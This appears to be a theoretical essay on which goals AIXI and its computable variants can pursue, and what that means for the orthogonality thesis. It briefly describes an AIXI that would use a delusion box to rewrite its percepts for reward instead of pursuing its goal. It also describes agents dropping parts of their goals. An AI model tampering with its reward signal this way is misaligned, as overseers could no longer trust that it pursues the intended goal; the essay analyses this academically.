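For the agent that has decided to press "grow", the event "the screen shows a diamond and there is one" has probability 1/2 and value 1, and "the screen shows a diamond and there isn't one" has probability 1/4 and value 0. The value of "the screen shows a diamond" is therefore 2/3, the same as in the conversion from programs to histories, but this time the agent didn't need a list of programs or a test that works on their memory.

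This approach suits goals that people can name but can't define in terms of physics. An agent could value diamonds before it knew about carbon atoms and keep valuing them after its theory of physics changed. If its utility function were defined over physical configurations, it would need a new one for each new theory.

A reviewer whose comments appear under the essay agrees that the problem is real but thinks the proposal offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution must specify the language in which the agent states its propositions and explain how observations change their values. The reviewer also denies that the problem requires giving up utility functions, citing infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which agents have beliefs about which computations the universe runs. However, that theory's monotonicity principle prevents an agent from preferring that a computation not run.

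Demski's argument is strongest against the computability requirement, although the example with Chaitin's constant showed that expectations can be uncomputable too. The argument is less helpful for settling what the goal refers to, because the value of 2/3 depends on the prior weights of the working machine and the fake one. If these weights were swapped, the same screen would be worth 1/3, and if the two machines always produced the same percepts, the agent could not learn from its observations which value was right.

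## Which goals fit the versions of AIXI that can be run or approximated?

Nobody can run AIXI, but several related agents are computable, or need only an oracle that a program can approximate in the limit. The conditions a goal must meet differ for each agent.

### AIXItl

Hutter's 2000 paper defining AIXI also contains a computable version, AIXItl, which limits computing time (t) and program length (l). His first attempt at a computable version mixed only environments that short, fast programs can compute, and planned by searching every branch. He rejected it because its guarantee meant little. In chess, for example, the agent would be at least as good as any player that searches every line in a reasonable time, but such players are very poor.

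AIXItl searches through policies instead. Each candidate program reads the history and outputs an action and a number, which should be a lower bound on the value of following that program from then on.

1. Go through every possible proof up to a fixed length. Keep each program for which some proof shows that its claims never exceed its true value, whatever the history.
2. Drop the programs longer than l bits.
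3. Run each remaining program for at most t steps. If it has not finished by then, set its claim to 0 and pick an arbitrary action for it.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the percept, and go back to step 3.

Suppose three programs fit within the limits.

| Program | Action | Claim | True value | What AIXItl does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 0.9 | 0.3 | Rejects it, because no proof supports the claim |
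| B | Left | 0.4 | 0.5 | Follows it |
| C | Right | 0.1 | 0.8 | Accepts it, but B has the higher claim |

AIXItl follows B, although C is better. Hutter acknowledges this limitation. He proved that AIXItl's claims are at least as high as those of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. If a program acts well but cannot justify its actions with a high claim, AIXItl follows one that can.

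Each action takes on the order of 2ˡ × t steps. With programs of up to 100 bits (about twelve characters of text) and a million steps for each, that is about 10³⁶ steps, which would take a computer running 10¹⁸ steps per second about 40 billion years. The proof search at the start usually takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. A designer who changes the goal has to repeat this search, since the proofs are about the value the goal defines.

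### Goals with provable lower bounds

AIXItl assigns a claimed value of 0 to any program that runs out of time, so 0 must be a lower bound on the program's true value, as it is when utility is never negative. Good programs must also be able to justify claims close to their true values.

A program can make verifiable claims about its value if that value is lower semicomputable, meaning that a computation can produce rising estimates that approach it. If the value is above 0.4, for example, the estimate passes 0.4 at some step, and the computation up to that step is a proof. The program can run this computation itself and print the result as its claim, so anyone who inspects the program can verify that it never claims too much. With more time, its claims approach the true value. Hutter therefore does not divide the value by the probability of the history. The division would leave the ranking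 of programs unchanged, but it would make the value a ratio, which a program can generally approach only in the limit.

Conversely, suppose a proof system proves only true statements, and the lower bounds it proves come arbitrarily close to the value. A program can list all the proofs and keep the highest bound found so far. This bound never falls and converges to the value, so the value is lower semicomputable.

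Wyeth and Hutter's theorem on general utilities therefore also shows which goals suit AIXItl. Under their worst-case rule, these include every utility function that is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. For such goals, AIXItl also provably converges to AIXI if the proof system is strong enough.

Some goals about the world also qualify. For example, the discounted number of steps at which a diamond exists has a lower semicomputable value once someone specifies which memory patterns count as diamonds. AIXItl's method works for any value with provable lower bounds, although Hutter defined the value as a sum of rewards. Yudkowsky's remark that AIXItl can only pursue functions of its sensory data is true of Hutter's definition.

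The goal "the red lamp never lights" does not qualify. In an environment where the lamp lights if and only if program p halts, every policy has value 1 if p runs forever and 0 if it halts. As with the halting-answer goal, no sound proof system can prove that the value is 1 for every p that runs forever. Discounted reward with only negative rewards also fails if we interpret missing probability as death, because a program can then approach the value only from above.

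### When the proofs run out

Leike shows that an unlucky choice of universal computer can leave AIXItl with no programs. He takes a program q that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and halts if it finds a contradiction. He then modifies the universal computer to run q for k steps at the start of each step k. If q has halted, every program's claimed value becomes 2, which is too high because values never exceed 1.

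If arithmetic is consistent, q never halts and the modified computer behaves exactly like the original. But a proof that some program never overstates its value would also prove that q never halts, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. AIXItl therefore accepts no programs, whatever the limits on time, program length and proof length. A stronger proof system would avoid this problem, but the same construction produces another one for that system.

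A similar trick works on the goal if utility is defined as discounted reward when q never halts and 0 for every history when it does. Since q never halts, this utility equals discounted reward. But a proof that any program has a value above 0 would again prove that arithmetic is consistent, so AIXItl can accept only programs that never claim a value above 0. It then has no basis for choosing between them. Two descriptions of the same utility function can therefore produce very different agents. A designer can avoid this by defining the goal with a program that approaches the utility from below.

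Leike calls AIXItl needlessly complicated. Since AIXI has limit computable ε-optimal policies, one can run a program that approximates such a policy, stop it after a fixed time, and use its current guess. The guesses converge as the time limit increases, and this method needs no proofs. It also works for more goals, since the upper bound for computable utility functions does not require utility to be non-negative or approachable from below on the death reading. However, nobody can tell how good the current guess is, whereas AIXItl has a proven lower bound on the value of the program it follows.

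### Monte Carlo AIXI

Neither method is practical. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues describe what they call the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. They replace the mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees, and the full search with random sampling.

The agent writes its history in bits. A suffix tree reads the most recent bits, starting with the latest, until it reaches a leaf. The leaf gives the probability that the next bit is 1. In an example from the paper, the history 1110 leads to a leaf with probability 0.3. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. After a zeros and b ones at a leaf, the probability of another 1 is

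$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

This is 1/2 before there are any data, and 0.7 after three ones and one zero.

The agent averages over all 458,330 trees with a depth of at most five instead of settling on one, giving a tree with an n-bit description a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The context tree weighting algorithm computes this average exactly. At each node, it averages the probability of the data if the tree stops there and the probability if the tree branches. A new bit therefore changes only the six nodes on one path, even though it affects the weights of all the trees.

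The planner, ρUCT, samples possible futures from this mixture and builds a search tree from them. It estimates the value at each node, and with enough samples the estimates converge to the true values. It also updates the mixture along each sampled future, so actions that bring useful information get higher estimates.

Veness and colleagues report "encouraging results" on various random and partially observable tasks. They also prove that the agent's predictions converge if the next percept depends only on the last n steps through a fixed rule and the trees are deep enough. The total expected squared error then grows no faster than the logarithm of time. For AIXI's own mixture, the total in any computable environment is at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the environment's shortest description.

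*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), which presents the same approach, claims that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". This seems overstated, at least in theory. If the agent picks up a key at step 1 that opens a door at step 1,000, and nothing in between shows that the agent has the key, a tree that uses only the last 50 bits cannot connect the two events.

### What Monte Carlo AIXI can pursue

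The versions of AIXI that can be run or approximated restrict the agent's beliefs much more than its goals. Veness and colleagues require only that each reward is bounded and that the agent maximises its total reward over the next m steps. They say their equations can also handle discounting.

The fixed horizon guarantees a best plan at each step, but the horizon moves forward with the agent. In the earlier example, a button pays 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. If the agent knows this rule and always looks ten steps ahead, its best plan is to press at the last of the ten steps. After one step the horizon has moved, and the best plan is again to wait. The agent therefore never presses the button and earns 0.

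The planner needs only a score for each sampled future, so a designer could replace the reward with any bounded, computable function of the history up to the horizon. This could make the agent's task easier. When the reward is part of the percept, the suffix trees have to learn to predict it, and they may be unable to if it depends on events long ago. A planner that computes the utility itself can use the whole history.

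Goals about the world do not fit, however. A suffix tree stores counts of past bits and does not simulate a room, so it has no memory pattern that could count as a diamond. A designer could at least try to write a test for diamonds using AIXI's programs, but replacing those programs with simpler hypotheses removes the memory patterns the test would examine.

### Agents that reason about agents like themselves

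No program in AIXI's mixture exactly simulates a world that contains an AIXI, and adding an ordinary oracle does not fix this. So when two AIXIs play a game against each other, neither has the true hypothesis in its mixture. In game theory, beliefs that give the truth positive probability contain a "grain of truth".

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Take a machine M that may print 0 or 1, and ask whether the probability that it prints 1 is greater than p. The oracle must follow two rules:

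- If M prints 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is "yes".
- If M prints 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is "no".

In all other cases, the oracle may answer "yes", "no" or at random. This freedom prevents a paradox. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. A definite "yes" would make M print 0, and a definite "no" would make it print 1, so both would be wrong. If the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, M prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so neither rule applies and the random answer is allowed.

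The oracle also fills in missing probability. Suppose M prints 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer "yes" when p is below 1/4 and "no" when p is above 1/2. Between these values it may give either answer, and an agent can use its answers to divide the missing 1/4 between the two symbols. Every interaction then continues forever, so the goal does not have to assign values to finite histories.

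To choose between actions α and β with values between 0 and 1, the agent asks about a machine that first flips a fair coin. On heads, the machine samples a future after α and prints 1 with a probability equal to that future's utility. On tails, it samples a future after β and prints 0 with a probability equal to that future's utility, and otherwise 1. The overall probability that it prints 1 is

$$\tfrac12V(\alpha)+\tfrac12\big(1-V(\beta)\big)$$

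This probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when α is the better action. If α has value 0.7 and the other action has value 0.4, for instance, the probability is 0.65. In a tie, the oracle may answer either way, and both actions are equally good. The agent can therefore act optimally without detecting ties, the step that added a level for AIXI.

Leike constructs a limit computable reflective oracle and a large, limit computable class of environments with a grain of truth. He had already published the main results in 2016 with Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists this work and a 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues as examples of using reflective oracles to allow environments that contain other AIXIs.

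Leike's strongest guarantee is for agents that use Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. In any unknown computable multi-agent environment, these agents converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. An agent that just maximises expected reward learns to predict the others but may explore too little to find its best response.

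His agents maximise discounted reward, but the comparison of α and β also works for any computable utility function scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To print 1 with probability equal to the utility, the machine picks a random number between 0 and 1, reads the sampled history until its bounds on the utility show whether the utility is above that number, and prints 1 if it is.

This method fails for "the red lamp never lights". The machine can detect the red lamp lighting, but if the lamp stays dark, it never has enough information to give the history utility 1, so it runs forever. The oracle may then fill in the missing probability so that a perfectly safe action appears worthless. The halting-answer goal has the same problem, because a machine that waits for program n to halt may never print anything.

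### The embedded universal agent

Even with a reflective oracle, these agents treat their own policies as separate from the environment. In November 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* dropped this assumption. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. The universal version gives positive weight to every computable universe, with more weight on simpler ones, and uses reflective oracles to obtain a grain of truth.

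This changes what an agent does even when its goal stays the same. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the copy does. An embedded agent may instead treat its choice as evidence about the copy's. If it expects the copy to make the same choice with probability 0.9, its expected reward is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting. It therefore cooperates, even though its goal is to maximize only its own reward.

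The paper argues that a simplicity prior naturally leads to such beliefs, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. It proves that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. This is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium because those beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

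Embedding also makes it harder to hold beliefs fixed while changing the goal. The true universe includes the agent's own policy, so changing the goal usually changes which universe is the true one. If the goal requires a policy that no machine in the class can produce, the agent's beliefs no longer contain a grain of truth. Suppose the agent uses a limit computable oracle and its goal is to say, for each program, whether it halts on every input. No policy that always stays close to optimal for this goal is limit computable, so the agent could not follow such a policy and also be part of its own hypotheses. AIXI avoids this conflict because its beliefs are only about its surroundings.

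### The distance to working systems

Genewein and colleagues say that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive, and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for building a modern engine. The simplest approximations need computing power to grow very rapidly for steady gains in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues count the work of Veness and colleagues among the more sophisticated approximations, but say the theory is not the main driver of modern AI.

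Genewein and colleagues see a possible connection between AIXI and large language models. A 2024 paper by Grau-Moya and colleagues suggests that training a large model to predict varied data could, in principle, approach universal prediction. According to Genewein and colleagues, work by Catt and colleagues (2023) and by Kim and Lee (2026) shows that such a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, with explicit planning then added to it. They consider these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

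If someone adds an explicit planner that scores predicted futures, the designer can replace the scoring function, much as in Monte Carlo AIXI. But developers also fine-tune models with reinforcement learning, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far this teaches a model to make decisions implicitly. Fine-tuning uses the reward to shape the model's parameters, so there may be no separate component to exchange for another utility function.

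### The variants compared

In the table, "computable" describes a single agent with all its limits fixed.

| Variant | Beliefs | Goals that fit | Computability level | Known guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | AIXI's full mixture, which enters through proofs | Those with provable lower bounds on value | Computable (Δ⁰₁) | Its claim is at least as high as that of any verified program within the limits |
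| Time-limited guesses at an ε-optimal policy | AIXI's full mixture | Computable goals on which late events, including endings, have little effect | Computable for a fixed time, Δ⁰₂ in the limit | Converges to an ε-optimal policy as the time limit rises |
| Monte Carlo AIXI | Suffix trees of limited depth | Bounded, computable scores for the next m steps | Computable (Δ⁰₁) | Predictions converge if percepts depend by a fixed rule on the last n steps |
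| Thompson sampling with a reflective oracle | A large class that includes environments containing similar agents | Discounted reward; the method extends to computable, continuous goals | Δ⁰₂ with a suitable oracle | Converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium when the goal is discounted reward |
| Embedded universal agent | All computable universes, and some that contain agents like itself | Reward; other goals only if the resulting policy stays within the class | Depends on the reflective oracle, which can be Δ⁰₂ | Converges to nearly best responses to its own beliefs |

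## Do these limits count against the orthogonality thesis?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis make claims of different strengths and exclude different goals, so a goal that refutes one version may be compatible with another.

The best-known version of the orthogonality thesis comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The goal doesn't have to be reasonable, which he illustrates with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this man is irrational, because the man could still plan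 impeccably.

Bostrom adds some weak constraints. An unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complex goal. To "have" a goal, an agent may need to connect it to its decision-making, which takes processing power. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he says the thesis is about what is logically possible and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal would be easy.

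Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis because he thinks the literal version is false. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself, a true statement which that version could not prove. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any remaining goal. For agents that people could build, he defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goal.

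Yudkowsky ties the thesis to tractability, meaning how hard it is to work out which actions would achieve the goal. In the weak form, for every tractable goal there is some possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, this agent also doesn't need to be complicated, inefficient or confused about itself, because it is "as tractable as the goal". Yudkowsky explains this with aliens who offer us a million dollars for each paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so an agent that simply wants paperclips should be able to do at least as well.

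Other goals are intractable. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any data into 512 random-looking bits, called a hash. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants the SHA-512 hash of the quantum state of the universe to be 0 as often as possible. If aliens offered to pay us for this, we would not know how to earn the money. We also couldn't earn it if they wanted the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that agents can optimise such goals.

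### Armstrong's argument from AIXI

An earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, posted online as *General purpose intelligence*, contains the boldest form of the argument from AIXI. Armstrong treats every goal as equivalent to maximising a utility function. He argues that AIXI is the best possible maximiser and that computable variants such as AIXItl are comparably efficient. Because "these methods work for whatever utility function is plugged into them", he concludes that the orthogonality thesis "seems trivially true" in the extreme theoretical case.

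This is false over an endless future, because a goal that always rewards waiting longer has no best policy, and an unbounded goal can give every policy an infinite or undefined expected utility. AIXItl needs goals whose value has provable lower bounds, and one of Armstrong's examples may not meet this condition. He turns a moral rule into a utility function by assigning 1 to histories in which the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 to all others. If the correct decisions are those that never lead to a certain harm, this goal has the same form as "the red lamp never lights", which doesn't suit AIXItl.

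The claim is much closer to the truth for an agent with a fixed lifetime. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, such an agent has finitely many possible histories, so any utility function over them is bounded. It also has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them is best. Armstrong mentions agents that make a finite number of decisions, and any real agent is presumably one of them. But a fixed lifetime doesn't make the best policy easy to find, and it doesn't help with every goal about the outside world. Even if the agent acts only once, its hypotheses may include worlds with arbitrarily many paperclips, so the expected number can still be infinite.

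The published version is more cautious. Armstrong now pairs each "measurable" goal with a reward signal and says that AIXI and its variants work for any such signal. In a footnote, he sets aside the question of how a signal comes to measure something in the world. Using reward signals avoids most of the mathematical problems, because AIXI always has a best policy for bounded, discounted reward.

However, it also weakens the conclusion. An AIXI rewarded for growing diamonds has the goal of receiving reward. If it expected more reward from a delusion box, which rewrites its percepts, it would use the box and stop growing diamonds. The argument shows that a highly intelligent agent can work towards almost any measurable goal as long as the reward signal stays accurate, but not that it can have that goal.

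In addition to his argument from AIXI, Armstrong imagines a super-agent with AIXI's resources and goal G that designs the most effective agent for G that could exist in our world. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis for G must claim that even this designer would fail, and that a highly motivated human society could not achieve G either. He considers these claims extraordinarily strong.

They are strong for ordinary goals, but not for every goal discussed so far. If the super-agent wants to maximise the expected number of paperclips, with no upper limit, its beliefs may give every design an infinite or undefined value, so it has no basis for choosing between them. And no human society can achieve the goal of answering every halting question correctly if people are algorithms, as Armstrong assumes.

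### One agent for every goal, or one for each

The argument from AIXI runs together two claims:

- For each goal, there is some highly intelligent agent that has it.
- There is a single highly intelligent design that accepts every goal.

The second claim implies the first, which is why AIXI looked so useful. A single formula with a free slot for the goal would prove the first claim for all goals at once. But a goal that doesn't fit the slot refutes only the second claim. Yudkowsky defends the first, writing that the thesis concerns the whole space of possible designs and isn't meant to hold for every architecture.

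To support Bostrom's thesis, we need an agent that succeeds by predicting and planning. If we counted any high-scoring program as intelligent, the first claim would be too easy to prove. For every continuous utility function over histories, some lookup table scores within 0.001 of the best, but a table of ten halting answers can't predict or plan.

A design that can accept many goals may need more computing than a specialised one. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post about an essay by Beren, describes full generality as one end of a trade-off. A specialised system can exploit patterns that recur in its own tasks, while a fully general one would need an impractical amount of computing. AIXI avoids this trade-off only because its definition puts no limit on computing. When computing is limited, replacing a system's goal could make it less capable, even if another system built for the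 new goal would be just as capable as the original was. This would count against the idea that a single system can be given any goal and remain equally capable, but not against the claim that each goal has some capable agent.

### Which versions do the problematic goals contradict?

The table applies the versions of the thesis to five goals. The second column is about Armstrong's original claim that AIXI works for any utility function.

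| Goal | Does it fit AIXI's slot? | Bostrom | Armstrong's restricted thesis | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button that always pays more for waiting | No, there is no best policy | Holds, except for perfect intelligence | Holds | Holds |
| Maximise the number of paperclips, with no limit | No, expected utility is infinite or undefined | Depends on what counts as the goal | Depends on what counts as the goal | Depends on what counts as the goal |
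| Say whether each program halts | Yes, but no program can follow the best policy | Holds if trying is enough | Unclear | Exempt as intractable |
| Create diamonds in the world | Not without changing the formula | Holds if the designer can specify a diamond | Set aside | Holds for other designs |
| Make the hash of the universe 0 | Only with the same change as for diamonds | Holds if trying is enough | Probably exempt, as too costly to check | Exempt as intractable |

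No agent can earn the most possible with the delayed button, because pressing later always earns more. So if perfect intelligence means following a best policy, it can't be combined with this goal. But an agent that waits a long time and then presses isn't defective. A person paid by aliens on the same terms would also have to pick a step and accept that a later one would have paid more.

Paperclips are a harder case for the strong form. At one point, Yudkowsky increases the aliens' offer to a galaxy's worth of resources for every new paperclip. A person who accepted would start making paperclips. But an agent with AIXI's beliefs that maximises the expected number of paperclips can't rank making them above doing nothing, because the expected number is infinite either way. The agent that wants paperclips then does worse than the person who gets paid for them, which contradicts the strong form.

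One reply is to give n paperclips a bounded utility, such as n/(n + 1,000), which still ranks guaranteed outcomes by their number of paperclips. The strong form of the thesis therefore survives if "wanting paperclips" means ranking outcomes in this way. It fails for an agent with universal beliefs if the goal also requires ranking gambles by the expected number of paperclips. Yudkowsky describes his paperclip maximiser this way, as asking how many "expected paperclips" an option would produce. Another reply is to keep the goal of maximising expected paperclips and drop the universal beliefs, since Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't require an agent to take every computable hypothesis seriously.

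Whether the halting-answer goal counts against the orthogonality thesis depends on whether an agent can have a goal that it can't achieve. Armstrong thinks it can. He calls disproving a basic law of logic "a perfectly fine goal for an intelligence to have", although nobody can achieve it within classical logic. Yet he also defines artificial intelligence by the ability to achieve goals, and says informally that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. An agent with an impossible goal never reaches the outcome it wants, so we would have to recognise its goal from what it tries to do and measure its intelligence on other tasks.

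It is also unclear whether Armstrong's condition of feasible complexity excludes the halting-answer goal. The goal takes one sentence to describe, so it isn't too complex in that sense. But checking the complete score would take forever, far longer than the twenty years he rules out. The answer depends on whether an agent must be able to check its score to act on it.

In another of Armstrong's constructions, a simple subroutine checks whether a capable AI is meeting a goal and punishes the AI if it isn't. This would work for many goals, but the subroutine can't fully enforce the halting-answer goal, because it can't always detect when the AI wrongly answers that a program halts.

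Uncomputable goals also affect what "more or less any goal" can mean. If we count every mathematical utility function as a goal, a finite agent could represent only a tiny fraction of them exactly. Bostrom's requirement that a goal be connected to the agent's decisions would then exclude almost all of them. The thesis makes more sense as a claim about goals that someone could state.

AIXI has trouble with goals about the world because no general rule picks out the diamonds in every possible program. Yudkowsky's comparison with a paid worker suggests that not every agent has this problem. People can tell a diamond from a picture of one well enough to earn the aliens' money, at least in the world they know. An agent could use similar knowledge without a rule for every program.

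The hash goal shows that a goal's level in the arithmetical hierarchy reveals little about how hard the goal is to achieve in practice. A program can quickly compute the hash of any data, so if someone specifies how to read a world's state from a program's memory, the discounted number of steps at which the hash is 0 is no higher in the hierarchy than the discounted number of steps at which a diamond exists. But if hashes behave like random strings, an agent that tries one state after another needs about 2⁵¹², or 10¹⁵⁴, attempts on average to find one whose hash is 0.

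Unlimited computing power removes this difficulty in a simple enough world. Suppose the agent knows a deterministic world exactly and has 522 choices to make, each between two actions. About 1,024 of the 2⁵²² possible sequences should lead to a hash of 0. A planner like AIμ could find one by checking every sequence, but no agent with realistic resources could do so. An argument about tractable goals therefore needs results about computing time, which the theorems on AIXI's computability do not provide.

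### Do the limits favour moral goals?

Armstrong distinguishes two ways the orthogonality thesis could fail for superintelligent agents that people build. Under "Incompleteness", such agents could not have certain goals. Under "Convergence", they would all end up with one of a small set of goals, often taken to be moral ones. The limits on universal agents could at most support Incompleteness, and whether they do depends on how it is defined. The draft requires only that "some goals" be impossible, so one impossible goal would be enough. The published version requires that "large categories of goals" be impossible.

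The limits do not depend on a goal's moral content. For example, one agent might count the paperclips it makes at each step and another the people it helps, with both counts discounted over time and capped at 1,000 per step. If both agents can read these numbers from their percepts, the two utility functions are computable and continuous, and they have the same horizon. Each goal then has an optimal policy and, with the universal mixture, a limit computable ε-optimal policy.

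The two goals also fail in the same way without the limits. An agent with universal beliefs that wants to help as many people as possible faces the same infinite expectations as one that wants as many paperclips as possible. If the numbers refer to the world and not to the agent's percepts, someone must specify what counts as a paperclip or as helping a person. Paperclips are probably easier to specify, since Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with such a simple goal than one with human-like values.

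The limits restrict the form of a goal, and form matters to some moral theories. Bounding a utility function changes how the agent ranks gambles, as it did with paperclips. It also changes how much helping each person counts. If helping n people has utility n/(n + 1,000), helping the first 1,000 adds about 500,000 times as much utility as helping another 1,000 after the first million. Someone who thinks every person counts equally, however many others have received help, would say this is a different goal.

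Discounting raises a similar objection, because it gives less weight to people the agent helps later. A committed paperclip maximiser could also object to both bounding and discounting, since under its original goal every paperclip counts equally, wherever and whenever it exists. The two changes therefore alter both the goal of helping people and the goal of making paperclips, but they don't make the paperclip maximiser care about people.

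### Would an agent keep its goal?

AIXI can't rewrite itself, so its theory doesn't cover which goals a self-modifying agent would keep. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some tractable utility functions can be stable under reflection in powerful AI systems with limited resources, though Christiano doesn't consider this the most likely case. Yudkowsky adds that he may not be quoting Christiano correctly.

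One possible reason is that a system that retrains parts of itself may be able to supervise them adequately only on goals that are direct functions of its sense data. The stable goals might then exclude goals friendly to humans, which Yudkowsky says would be bad news for alignment.

If Christiano's suggestion is right, it contradicts the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky's exemption for intractable goals covers only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve the goal. If an agent had special trouble keeping one goal and not another, he would count that as evidence against orthogonality.

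He sees no sign of such trouble in research on tiling agents, which build successors that share their goals. The designs he describes can reflect on themselves and leave the utility function open. As of early 2017, however, the latest design's computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions it considered. If size 10 took 2 to the power 2¹⁰ steps, the number of steps would have 309 digits. Christiano's suggestion concerns systems with limited resources, so these designs don't refute it.

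Bostrom points out that an agent also has a reason to change its goal by deleting any part of its utility function that takes a lot of memory or computation and is unlikely to make a difference. In the halting-answer goal, all the questions after the 40th are together worth less than a trillionth of the total. An agent might forget them to use its memory for the earlier ones, which would leave it with a goal that a finite table can satisfy. This pressure favours goals that take little memory or computation to represent, whatever they are about. If human values are complicated, it could affect them more than a goal about paperclips.

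### Bad choices of universal computer

Another objection to the orthogonality thesis starts from AIXI's beliefs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a bad choice of universal computer can give AIXI beliefs, called a dogmatic prior, that make it follow almost any computable policy.

Take a computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. For a small number ε, they then build the new mixture

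$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows π, ν makes the same predictions as ξ, so experience never changes their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent always gives ν a weight of about 0.99. Suppose doing nothing has an expected value of 0.3, where values range from 0 to 1. Doing anything else has a value of at most 0.0099, because ν predicts no reward after any deviation. The agent therefore does nothing, even if another action has a value of 0.9 under the ordinary mixture ξ. It deviates from π only if its expected value under π becomes very low.

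The resulting behaviour can be worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter consider a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π predicts only every third bit correctly, a prior that is dogmatic about π makes AIXI follow π and earn an average reward of 1/3, whereas random guessing would average 1/2.

They also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Each program on the new computer starts with a key of m bits, one for each step. If a bit is 1, the computer flips the agent's action at the corresponding step before passing it to the environment. All keys have equal weight, so the environment effectively receives random actions whatever the agent chooses. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

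Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. An AIXI built on one universal computer can score close to the minimum on a test based on another, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on some tests.

Michael Timothy Bennett makes the philosophical objection. Bennett (2023) argued that theories of intelligence repeat the split between mind and body by separating software from hardware, a mistake he calls computational dualism. In his view, we can't make objective claims about how well software performs while ignoring what interprets it. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, Bennett (2025) applies this to AIXI. He treats the universal computer as a kind of body, because it interprets and thus determines everything AIXI does, and infers that intelligence depends on embodiment. He then argues that every body is biased towards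 some goals, so intelligence and goals are not independent.

The dogmatic prior supports part of this argument. An agent that uses the same mixture ξ′ but minimises its reward expects 0.3 from doing nothing and almost none from deviating, so it deviates. If the run of zero rewards that ν predicts then fails to appear, the agent rules out ν and plans with the ordinary mixture. A maximiser with the same beliefs keeps doing nothing, so for a fixed universal computer, how well an agent does can depend on its goal.

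But a bias in one body doesn't show that high intelligence excludes any goal, because a designer who wants a capable maximiser may be free to choose a different universal computer. Bennett says that every policy can be optimal with the right body. His argument works better against the claim that one fixed agent can accept every goal equally well. Bennett called his target the "strong orthogonality thesis" in the abstract of his preprint's first version, but the second version drops "strong". Armstrong had already declined to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely in any dynamical sense, and defended only the existence of suitable agents.

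We might also try to exclude bad universal computers, such as the ones in Leike and Hutter's proofs, which they call unnatural. One proposal is to require that the chosen computer and a reference computer can each simulate the other with a short extra program. The dogmatic prior comes close to passing this test. With ε = 0.01, the bad computer needs at most 7 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. For the ordinary computer to simulate the bad one, the extra program has to describe π, but that description is short if π is "do nothing". The test also depends on the reference computer, so we would still need a way to rule out bad choices of that computer.

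Extra exploration helps more. The agent BayesExp eventually achieves, on average over time, the best value still available to it, whichever universal computer defines its beliefs. It does so by taking exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to lose a great deal of reward or be dangerous. The agent can meet this guarantee even after falling into a trap, because the best policy available from there may earn very little. Such a guarantee makes the agent less dependent on its prior but doesn't ensure that it achieves its goal.

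### Can we separate goals from beliefs?

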